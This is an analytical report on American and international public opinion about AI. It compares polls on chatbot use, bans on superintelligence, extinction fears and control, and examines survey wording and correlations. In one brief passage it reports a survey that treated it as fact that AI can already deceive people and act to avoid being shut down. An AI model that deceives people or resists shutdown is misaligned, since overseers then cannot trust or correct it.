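Adults under 30 use AI more than anyone and think worse of it than most. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, broke down Pew's February results:

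| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Expect a negative effect on society | Unsure about society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35% | 21% |

Part of the age difference arises because older people are less likely to have an opinion (last column). If the unsure are left out, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups falls from 13 points to about 8. But a gap remains when people have to choose. In the ABC poll, 65% of those under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older.

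On other questions, young adults do not stand out. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June, compared with 59% of those 65 and over. Majorities of every age group say AI is moving too fast. Gallup found that 75% of young adults expected job losses, compared with 84% of people aged 45 to 59.

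Heavy users of AI view it less negatively than other people do. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 people in February and March, 34% of heavy users gave negative answers about AI, compared with 46% of non-users and 47% of light users. Still, only 23% of heavy users gave positive answers. Some of the association between use and approval surely arises because people who dislike AI avoid it. Young people think worse of AI despite using it more, so something else about being young must outweigh any goodwill that comes with use.

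That something else may be a fear of losing one's own abilities. Gottfried and colleagues report that 20% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt their creativity, nearly as many as the 25% who thought chatbots helped it. Among people 65 and over, 2% saw harm. Fewer older people use chatbots, but even among users, roughly three in ten of those under 30 saw harm, compared with one in ten of those 65 and over.

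Worries about work may also help explain why young adults are becoming less optimistic about AI. They may be no more likely than others to expect job losses, but they have more of their careers ahead of them. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cautions that AI job losses are much rarer than people believe, and that remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners may explain some of the weak hiring of young office workers. Even if young people are wrong to blame AI, that belief could still affect how they vote.

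Women are more negative about AI than men, and access to the technology doesn't explain why. In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots, though men were more likely to use them daily. Men split almost evenly on whether AI would be good (29%) or bad (27%) for them over the next 20 years, while 17% of women expected a good effect and 33% a bad one. More women than men (68% to 58%) said AI was advancing too quickly.

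Richer people like AI more. In the April Fox News poll, 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed it favorably, compared with 43% of all voters. In the earlier Fox poll, 61% of voters in households earning less than $50,000 said AI was of little or no use in their daily lives, compared with 53% overall. Well-paid people are more likely to do the office work that chatbots help with, which could explain both results. But in the ABC poll, people at all income levels were about equally likely to see a high risk of greater inequality from AI.

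### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about it. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). About half of Americans were more concerned, a share matched only in Italy, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The share was lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%).

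"More excited than concerned" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries, so low concern does not imply enthusiasm. India's 19% should also be interpreted cautiously, because people who have heard little about AI may have no view, and in several countries the groups that worried most were also less likely to answer the question.

Heavy use of AI combined with anxiety about it may be a mainly American pattern among young people. In most of the countries surveyed, people aged 50 and over were more worried than those under 35, by 59% to 18% in Greece. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were also more likely to be excited about it. Among South Koreans, 39% of those who had heard a lot were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Assuming that familiarity increases worry everywhere would mean generalizing from the United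 States.

China is harder to compare with other countries because Pew's 25-country survey does not include it. The review by Dreksler and colleagues described its public as often more optimistic than those of the United States and Britain. Surveys that recruit only internet users probably exaggerate such optimism where many people are rarely or never online, because they reach too few of those people. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries, people who go online less often are more worried about AI than those who go online more often (52% compared with 20% in Greece).

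## What people say about AGI and superintelligence

In polls, the share of Americans who would stop companies from building AI more capable than people has ranged from a fifth to two-thirds. Much of that spread seems to come from how the pollsters described the technology and which other answers they allowed. Polls consistently find that very few people want developers to go as fast as they can.

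### Support for building advanced AI

In 2018 the public was almost evenly divided over developing high-level machine intelligence. After reading the definition of the term, 31% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents supported developing it and 27% opposed it, while 29% took neither side and 12% didn't know, according to the Center for the Governance of AI. On a five-point scale, average support was only about a quarter of a point lower than for AI in general. More respondents expected the machines to harm humanity in the long run (34%) than opposed building them, so at least 7% expected harm but did not oppose development. No demographic group had a majority in favor. Women were less supportive than men, which Zhang and Dafoe contrast with the claim that mainly men worry about advanced AI.

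In two 2023 surveys, majorities supported banning or preventing AI smarter than humans. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked 1,099 adults about a list of possible bans between May and July. The respondents came from commercial online panels and were matched to the census, and 62.9% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. That September, YouGov polled 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulating AI. In that poll, 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence (Vox, *AI that's smarter than humans?*), while 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know (PC Gamer, *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*).

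Comparing the 27% from 2018 with the 63% from 2023 would exaggerate any change in opinion. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe offered a neutral answer, which more than a quarter of respondents chose. High-level machine intelligence, as they defined it, is also less advanced than AI "smarter than humans" or superintelligence.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote that, to its knowledge, Bryson Gillette's survey was the first large public one specifically about American attitudes toward developing AGI and superintelligence. This is wrong as stated, because Zhang and Dafoe had interviewed the same number of people seven years earlier about machines that roughly fit the usual definition of AGI. Both surveys from 2023 also included questions about smarter-than-human AI, though with about half as many respondents. It would be easier to defend the claim that Bryson Gillette's survey was the first large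 public one mainly about advanced AI. Bryson Gillette devoted most of its questionnaire to the subject and asked about two levels of advanced AI separately. Zhang and Dafoe's questions on the subject were part of a general survey about AI, and AIMS was mostly about whether machines can have minds and deserve moral concern.

### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

The institute's headline figure of 64% combines two groups. In Bryson Gillette's full results, 30% of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The remaining 34% or so would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable.

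| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Not until it is safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The last row includes the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". (The firm's written summary puts supporters of expert-level AI at just under one in ten, but its breakdowns show 17%.) Total opposition is only seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, while the share answering "never" is 13 points higher. Greater capability seems to change the kind of objection people have more than the number who object.

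If a company announced a superintelligence and published reassuring safety tests, people who said "not until it is safe" might drop their opposition, depending on who ran the tests, but those who said "never" would have no reason to. Respondents most often wanted international scientific organizations and national regulators to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, and technology companies came fourth. Most Americans also doubt that companies will develop AI responsibly, so a company's own assurances might persuade few of the 34%.

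Several polls from 2026 show how much support for a ban or a pause depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. The survey asked about a ban on building systems more powerful than existing ones until researchers proved them safe. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) says the ban would make building such systems illegal "for the time being". Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety measures, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control, to the ban by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of voters therefore chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over safety measures.

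In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave respondents four options for the pace of powerful AI development. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language news report, says that 30% wanted a pause until experts could assess its safety, 47% wanted a slowdown for the same purpose, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up. In mid-September, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted to pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know.

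The highest recent figure comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence that could resist being shut down. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Because one question covered both measures, the result can't show how many people wanted the permanent ban.

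| Poll | Strictest option | Alternative | Chose the strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety measures | 21% |
| Quinnipiac, in El Balad, September 2026 | Pause on powerful AI | Slow down, keep pace or speed up | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | Several, including "not until safe" | 30% |
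| Politico, in The Blaze, September 2026 | Pause on AI development | Continue | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Pause, plus permanent ban on superintelligence | Oppose the bill | 68% |

Between a fifth and a third of people choose the strictest restriction when a poll offers a milder one, compared with between about half and two-thirds when it doesn't. The polls differ in other ways, but the AI Policy Institute's two results come from the same voters and the same description of the ban, so the milder option must account for most of the gap between them. Similarly, most people in CBS News's September poll wanted AI development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop completely.

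Few findings about attitudes toward advanced AI are as consistent as the low support for rapid or unregulated development. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 5% of respondents wanted development to proceed as quickly as possible. In Quinnipiac's, 5% wanted to speed it up, and in the AI Policy Institute's, 8% preferred no regulation to mandatory safety measures.

Pollsters find larger majorities when they ask people to agree with a statement. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of voters agreed, and 8% disagreed, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them." Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%) hardly differed. But disagreeing means saying that companies may build AI they can't show they can control, and many enthusiasts for superintelligence wouldn't say that. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them.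 In the AIMS survey, 71.0% supported government regulation that slows down AI development, though only 48.9% had said development was too fast. Caution among the 18.6% who were unsure about the pace may explain some of this 22.1-point gap, but not all of it.

### Extinction and loss of control

Several polls besides those above have asked whether AI might destroy humanity or escape human control. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov poll in August 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from September 2026. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted in May and June 2026. Reuters and Ipsos asked about loss of control in October 2026. Quotation marks in the table show a pollster's own words.

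| Poll | Date | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of AI | June 2018 | Expect the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence to be "extremely bad", possibly human extinction | 12% |
| AIMS, in Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | Agree that "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | 47.9% |
| AIMS, in Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ..." | 51.5% |
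| AIMS, in Anthis and colleagues | May–July 2023 | Agree that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems" | 57.2% |
| YouGov, in WIOD | August 2023 | Believe that AI could someday threaten the existence of humanity | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| YouGov, in Future of Life Institute | March 2025 | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
| The Argument, in Jain | May–June 2026 | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
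| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Agree that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it | 84% |
| Politico, in The Blaze | September 2026 | Think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or that the risk is significant | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
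| ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | See a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Reuters and Ipsos | October 2026 | Say AI "could get out of control" | 62% |

The changes down the last column don't show that fear rose, fell and rose again, because the polls asked different questions. The same person could count as alarmed in one poll and calm in the next without changing her mind. For example, someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity would probably tell YouGov that AI could someday threaten the human race, and tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned. But she would disagree that extinction was likely, and might describe the risk to Politico as moderate, as 26% of respondents did.

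Polls taken at about the same time differ as much as polls taken years apart. Figures on extinction ranged from 48% to more than 75% in the spring and summer of 2023, and from 33% to 73% in September and October 2026. Results can differ even when the wording is the same. AIMS copied its question about concern from YouGov and found 51.5%, while YouGov had found 46%.

The 12% from 2018 is especially easy to misread. It is a share of people, because Zhang and Dafoe asked each person to pick one expected outcome. The woman who feared a one-in-ten risk would have picked something milder. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers instead gave a probability for every outcome. They assigned an average of 9% to "extremely bad", which is not directly comparable to the 12% despite the similar number.

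Some AIMS respondents also gave answers that seem to conflict. Since 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction and 57.2% agreed that humanity would be able to control it, at least 5% agreed with both. These people may have been thinking of a person using a controllable AI to cause extinction, or they may have tended to agree with whatever statement they were shown.

The Politico and Quinnipiac polls came in a month when current and former employees of AI companies were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone. On Zaller and Feldman's theory, that news would have been among the first things respondents thought of, so it may have raised both figures.

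Fear of extinction doesn't necessarily make AI a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but just 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, left AI out of their top two. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Another possibility is that many people who answer "likely" don't believe it in the way they believe that rents are rising. The poll results fit both explanations, which lead to opposite forecasts of backlash.

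The people who fear extinction from AI may not be the same people who oppose building advanced AI. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 62% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about extinction, compared with 29% of those 65 and older. In Bryson Gillette's survey two years later, opponents of superhuman AI were older than the general public, and supporters were younger. Either the age pattern reversed within two years, or young people can fear a technology and still be more willing than older people to see companies build it.

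### When people expect it

The public expects advanced AI soon, and already did years before chatbots were common. In 2018, the median respondent in Zhang and Dafoe's survey saw a 54% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers using the same method as the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the public's forecast gave a 50% chance by 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

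Zhang and Dafoe doubted that their easier definition explained much of the gap. They pointed to a 2017 pilot survey in which the public also gave early dates under a different definition. But that definition described programs with the intelligence of "an average human being", which is much easier to achieve than beating all humans at all tasks. The pilot therefore couldn't show how the public would have answered the researchers' question. A median of 54% is also close to what you would expect if many people said "fifty-fifty" to mean that they had no idea.

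Respondents in later surveys gave dates just as early, with AIMS medians of two to five years. In the autumn of 2025, 49% of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. Few of them accepted the suggestion, in the description they had read, that expert-level AI could quickly lead to superhuman AI, so they weren't simply repeating the description.

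Three-quarters of adults also expected someone to develop expert-level AI, while 15% expected the government or technical limits to stop it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. At least 31% of adults must have both objected to superhuman AI under current conditions and expected someone to develop it.

These answers count against Herd's claim that people who ignore the danger mostly don't expect real AGI soon enough to think about it. Many people say they expect it soon but still rank other issues higher. Herd could still be right if many of the dates they gave are non-attitudes, as some in the AIMS survey may well be.

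### What people picture

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job, and that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, robots came back and killed everybody. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) includes his interview alongside a poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Theusch could have had either the trucks or the robots in mind when he thought about control.

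Most pollsters offer fixed answers, so there is little direct evidence of what people imagine AGI or superintelligence to be, and researchers have to rely on indirect evidence for now. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults, but its opening question was about AI broadly. The same method would work well for questions about superintelligence.

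In the AIMS survey, fewer people wanted to ban smarter-than-human AGI than any of the other four technologies listed. More wanted to ban robot-human hybrids (72.3%), AI-enhanced humans (71.1%) and sentient AI (69.5%), and slightly more wanted to ban data centers large enough to train smarter-than-human systems (64.4%). Much of the opposition may therefore come from a general unease about machines that resemble or merge with people. The survey itself may have encouraged respondents to think of AI this way, because its definition of "robots/AIs" mentioned virtual copies of human brains and many of its questions were about suffering and rights.

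Bryson Gillette asked people to rate six risks as reasons not to develop superhuman AI. Between 61% and 66% called each one a good reason, and human extinction scored about the same as the replacement of human decision-making. People may have thought any one of these risks was reason enough. They may also have relied on the affect heuristic, answering all six questions from a general feeling about superhuman AI. Another 23% called possible extinction a *bad* reason not to develop the technology. Some of them probably meant that extinction would be bad, in which case the survey underestimates how many people saw it as a reason to hold back.

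Many people seem to think of AI as a weapon at least as readily as they think of it as a machine that rebels. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, but even more worry that people will use it to harm others. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, drew the same conclusion from the Quinnipiac poll. Strict rules about who can use a superintelligence might satisfy a voter who thinks of it as a weapon, but they wouldn't reassure someone who expects it to escape.

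The public is less sure that chatbots lack goals of their own than Herd assumed. On a scale from 0 to 100, AIMS respondents gave large language models, the technology behind chatbots, an average of 43 for having their own motivations and 44 for seeking power. When Anthis and colleagues asked whether any existing AI was sentient, 19% said yes and 39% weren't sure. Some of these people may see a superintelligence with goals as a stronger version of something they think already exists.

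People who know more about current AI are more opposed to developing superhuman AI, at least by one measure. Bryson Gillette asked respondents which of 16 things AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or developed only after it is proven safe, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But the correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so being alarmed about AI helped people score well. Respondents who called themselves experts leaned the other way, and 52% of those who worked in AI supported unrestricted development.

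## Whether the same people hold the same view of both

Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey is the most direct evidence on how many people resemble the nurse, who liked her note-taking program but wanted nobody to build a superintelligence. They asked the same 2,000 Americans how much they supported or opposed developing AI and, later in the survey, developing high-level machine intelligence. The Center for the Governance of AI reports a correlation of 0.61 between the two answers.

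The correlation between the two answers was 0.61, where 0 would mean that a person's first answer was no help in predicting the second, and 1 would mean that it predicted the second exactly. People who were keener than average on AI therefore tended to be keener than average on high-level machine intelligence, with many exceptions. In a sample this large, chance is unlikely to have shifted the correlation by more than 0.03 either way.

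The totals set a minimum for how many people viewed the two differently. Developing AI had 41% support, and developing high-level machine intelligence had 31%. Even if everyone in the 31% was also in the 41%, nearly a quarter of AI's supporters did not support high-level machine intelligence. By the same reasoning, at least a fifth of those who opposed high-level machine intelligence did not oppose AI.

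### What a correlation of 0.61 amounts to

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of answers that goes along with variation in the other. Here that share is 0.61 × 0.61, or about 37%. The remaining 63% comes from other influences on people's answers, including chance.

Another way to read the correlation of 0.61 is to split people into a more favorable half and a less favorable half on each question, then count how many are in the same half both times. If both views follow a bell curve and vary together in the standard way (a *bivariate normal* model), that share is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For 0.61, this gives 0.5 + 0.656/3.142, or about 71%, compared with 50% if the two views were unrelated. The other 29% or so would be in the more favorable half on one question and the less favorable half on the other.

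The 71% is approximate because respondents chose from five answers and many chose the middle one. Readers can make an exact count from the public data, whose location is given in GovAI's *Appendix A* (GovAI is the Center's short name).

Attitudes toward current AI predict attitudes toward advanced AI well for people with strong views for or against AI, but poorly for people with more moderate views. Under the same model, somebody one standard deviation more supportive of AI than average has a 78% chance of being more supportive than average of high-level machine intelligence. The chance rises to 94% at two standard deviations and is close to 50% for somebody near the average.

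### Noise and shared habits

Researchers can correct for random answers by rearranging the earlier formula and dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If each question has a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.61/0.8, or about 0.76. At that correlation, the two views share 58% of their variation, and 78% of people are in the same half of the sample on both.

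The reliability of 0.8 is an assumption. Zhang and Dafoe asked each question only once, so nobody knows how reliable the answers were. Reliabilities of 0.6 would give a corrected correlation of 1.02, above the maximum of 1, so the answers can't have been very unreliable unless something besides people's views made them match.

"Don't know" answers probably lowered the correlation too. About 10% of respondents answered "don't know" about AI and 12% about high-level machine intelligence, and the survey's standard procedure was to give these people the average score. If they otherwise resembled everyone else, the correlation among people with an opinion on both questions was between 0.62 and 0.69, depending on how many were unsure about both.

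Other features of the survey may have made the correlation too high. In the questionnaire, reproduced in GovAI's *Appendix B*, the two questions have almost the same wording and the same answer options, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Some people avoid extreme answers whatever the subject, and some want to appear consistent. Suppose such habits account for 10% of the variation in each answer, real views for 70% and noise for 20%. The correlation between real views would then be (0.61 − 0.10)/0.70, or 0.73. With noise still at 20%, habits would have to account for nearly a third of the variation to bring this correlation down to 0.61.

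Habits of this kind also matter for Converse's theory of non-attitudes. If seven in ten people had answered each question independently at random, the correlation could not have been much above 0.30. The actual correlation is too high for most people to have guessed afresh each time. But people could still have made up an opinion of AI on the spot and kept to it until the end of the survey, which took the median respondent 13 minutes, according to GovAI's *Appendix C*.

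Respondents answered the question about AI early in the survey and the one about high-level machine intelligence near the end, after questions about matters such as job losses and an AI arms race with China. The gap would have weakened any urge to be consistent, but the questions in between also gave people new things to worry about. Average support fell from 0.25 for AI to 0.01 for high-level machine intelligence, on a scale from −2 to 2. Some of that drop may be a reaction to ten minutes of thinking about AI's problems.

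### Whose views diverge

GovAI looked for groups whose support for high-level machine intelligence was higher or lower than expected from their support for AI. The figures below show how far each group differs from a comparison group, in standard deviations, after adjusting for other personal characteristics. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Group | Compared with | Support for AI | Support for high-level machine intelligence | The same, with support for AI held constant |
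|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 73 and over | Aged 18–37 | −0.16 | +0.12 | +0.22* |
| College graduates | High school or less | +0.18* | Less than +0.01 | −0.11 |
| Computer science or programming experience | No such experience | +0.30* | +0.36* | +0.17* |
| Men | Women | +0.17* | +0.18* | +0.08 |
| Democrats | Republicans | +0.20* | +0.11 | −0.02 |

Graduates supported AI more than people who had not gone past high school, but they were no more supportive of high-level machine intelligence. Among people who supported AI equally, graduates tended to support high-level machine intelligence slightly less than the high-school group did. GovAI describes this difference as significant in its text but does not mark it with an asterisk in its table, so the evidence is borderline.

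The oldest respondents diverged in the opposite direction, which is rather puzzling given their other answers. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reported that 85% of people over 73 rated the problems of managing AI as very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. Perhaps older people wanted careful management and were content for development to continue under it. But only 176 respondents were 73 or over, and Bryson Gillette found the opposite pattern in 2025, when opponents of superhuman AI were older than the general public. The age result from the 2018 survey is too unreliable to use in a forecast.

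Programmers were more supportive than others of both AI and high-level machine intelligence, and they supported high-level machine intelligence more than their view of AI alone would predict. Part of this extra support may be a statistical artifact, because controlling for a noisy measure of their view of AI doesn't completely remove that view's influence.

### Liking AI and fearing the singularity

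A brief search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that repeated Zhang and Dafoe's pair of questions, though one may exist. Newer surveys often measure only one side of the comparison. Palm and colleagues, for instance, asked about concerns, support for further development, and benefits and risks, but their main questions were all about AI in general. Dreksler and colleagues describe research on public opinion of AI as fragmented and AI as a shifting concept.

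Because of that shift, the 0.61 may no longer hold. When Zhang and Dafoe asked some of their respondents which technologies used AI, 64% picked social robots and 36% picked Google Search, according to the Center for the Governance of AI. Many people in 2018 already associated "AI" with something futuristic, which could have made the two questions seem more alike. Respondents read a list of everyday applications before giving their view of AI, which would have reduced this effect but probably didn't remove it. Americans in 2026 have used chatbots and may distinguish more sharply between AI and advanced AI, or they may see chatbots as an early version of the more capable machines.

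The closest recent study, *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), is much smaller, surveying 159 Americans on Prolific. The *technological singularity* is the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself, a more extreme prospect than high-level machine intelligence. The sample was not representative, since all participants had perfect approval records on at least 30 earlier studies, 56% leaned left, and 39% could program.

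Participants rated AI on four scales, such as bad to good and dangerous to safe. They also said how far they agreed with statements about the singularity, some about general feelings ("Technological singularity makes me feel good") and some about fears, such as AI becoming uncontrollable. The correlations with attitudes toward AI were quite different:

| Measure | Correlation with attitude toward AI | Shared variation |
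|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings about the singularity | 0.57 | 32% |
| Expecting good consequences from it | 0.58 | 34% |
| Expecting bad consequences from it | −0.35 | 12% |
| Fear of it | −0.30 | 9% |

The correlation of 0.57 is close to Zhang and Dafoe's 0.61, but with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.67. Fear of the singularity is much more weakly correlated with liking AI, with a plausible range from −0.15 to −0.44. Someone who liked AI more than the median participant had about a 60% chance of also fearing the singularity less than the median.

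Measurement noise explains little of why the correlation between fear and attitudes is weak. The fear scale had a reliability of 0.95 and the attitude scale 0.94, so correcting for noise only changes the correlation from −0.30 to −0.32. These reliabilities measure how well the items in a scale agree on one occasion, not whether people would answer the same way a month later. A more natural explanation is that people can find AI good and useful today and still fear losing control of it later. Favorable opinions of current AI would then be weak evidence that people aren't afraid of advanced AI, and fear is at least as likely to lead to a backlash as a general lack of enthusiasm.

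How much people used AI predicted their views of the singularity even less well. People who used AI more liked it slightly more (a correlation of 0.23), but the correlations of use with feelings about the singularity (0.09) and with fear of it (−0.11) were too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Older participants also felt somewhat worse about the singularity, which is another reason to doubt the age result from 2018.

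Coelho and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone should stop or restrict AI development, so their suggestion that public resistance to further development may be fairly low doesn't follow from their results. They base it on the finding that neither fear nor expected harm significantly predicted attitudes toward AI in their full statistical model. The average participant rated AI above the middle of its scale (4.79 out of 7) and the singularity below the middle of a different scale (2.61 out of 5).

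### From AI in general to AI in war

Researchers can also test whether general attitudes toward AI carry over to a specific use that few people know firsthand. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyzes how appropriate these people found six military uses of AI. The mildest was analyzing satellite images to find supply routes, and the most extreme was a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

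General attitudes toward AI strongly predicted support for military AI. The best predictor was how much people thought AI would benefit society, for example by helping the economy grow. For each extra point on the seven-point benefits scale, support for military AI was 0.45 points higher, with other attitudes held constant. The equivalent figure for hawkishness, or readiness to use military force, was 0.17. On a standardized scale, the figure for benefits was 0.63, which can't be compared with Zhang and Dafoe's 0.61 because they are different kinds of statistics.

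Jungherr and colleagues conclude that everyday experience of AI may influence opinion on military AI more than fear of killer robots does. Their evidence is indirect, since their scale measured what people expect AI to do for society, not their experience of using it. In Coelho's small sample, using AI and liking it were only weakly related.

The uses in the survey also differ in how autonomously the machine acts, which is where advanced AI would differ most from current AI. In all nine countries, people were least supportive of the system that kills without human involvement. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no link with support for the six uses taken together (−0.02 on the standardized scale), but a clear one with support for this system (−0.17). Belief in AI's benefits was still the strongest predictor of support for it, at 0.74. Support fell as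 the machine became more autonomous, but people who believed more strongly in AI's benefits remained more supportive than those who believed in them less. If people respond to superintelligence in the same way, a forecaster could correctly identify who will object least and still overestimate how many will approve.

Jungherr and colleagues found that, with other attitudes held constant, people who saw more risk in AI, including job losses, loss of control and threats to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive of military AI (0.13 on the standardized scale). The link was fairly consistent across countries. The researchers had registered the opposite prediction before the survey.

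Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. Some people may think their own country needs a dangerous technology if its rivals are developing it. Others may regard AI as powerful and so rate both its risks and its usefulness as high. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate these explanations. Some respondents may also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would produce a small positive link by itself.

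Coelho and colleagues' model produced a similarly odd result. Among people with equally positive feelings about the singularity, those who feared it more had somewhat better attitudes toward AI. The overall correlation between fear and attitude was still negative, so this doesn't mean that fear makes people like AI. Both studies suggest that the number of people who call AI dangerous is an unreliable measure of how many want to stop it. A voter who fears superintelligence could support either a ban or a national program to build it before China does.

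### Why the correlation can't forecast a national shift

The correlation between support for current AI and support for advanced AI measures whether people who are more supportive than average of one also tend to be more supportive than average of the other. It doesn't measure how much the public supports either. If everyone's support for advanced AI fell by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same.

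Suppose that, after a serious accident, all of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents with an opinion on high-level machine intelligence had moved one step toward opposition, except those already strongly opposed. Support would have fallen from 31% to 8%, and opposition would have risen from 27% to 57%. The people who liked AI most would still have been the least opposed, so the correlation between the two attitudes would have been much the same. Knowing that correlation in advance would not have helped a forecaster predict the change.

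Human height works the same way. Tall parents tend to have tall children, but average heights also rose in many countries during the twentieth century as food and health improved. Nobody could have predicted that rise from the similarity between parents and children, because the differences between families had other causes. People's views of AI vary with sex, income and trust in science, among other things, but a change in overall public opinion is more likely to come from events that reach everybody at once.

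In 2018, a person one standard deviation more supportive of AI than average was typically 0.61 standard deviations more supportive of high-level machine intelligence. This correlation also doesn't show how far support for advanced AI would fall if support for AI fell, because that would depend on the cause. Rising electricity bills near data centers might turn people against AI companies without changing what they think of superintelligence. A machine that visibly escaped its operators' control might turn people against superintelligence but not against everyday uses of AI such as translation apps.

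A panel that answered both questions every year would provide better evidence. Researchers could then check whether the people who had become more negative about current AI since the last interview had also become more negative about advanced AI.

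## What experiments show about wording and information

A survey taken at one moment shows which groups like AI more than others, but not what would change people's minds. To find that out, researchers change one thing, such as a label, a description or a news headline, for a randomly chosen part of the sample. Because the choice is random, the groups should otherwise be alike. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the change.

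People with settled views of AI should give much the same answer whatever a pollster calls it. People who answer from whatever comes to mind, as Zaller and Feldman described, should change their answers when the wording changes. Wording should not affect the answers of Converse's guessers, because they choose at random.

### Changing the label

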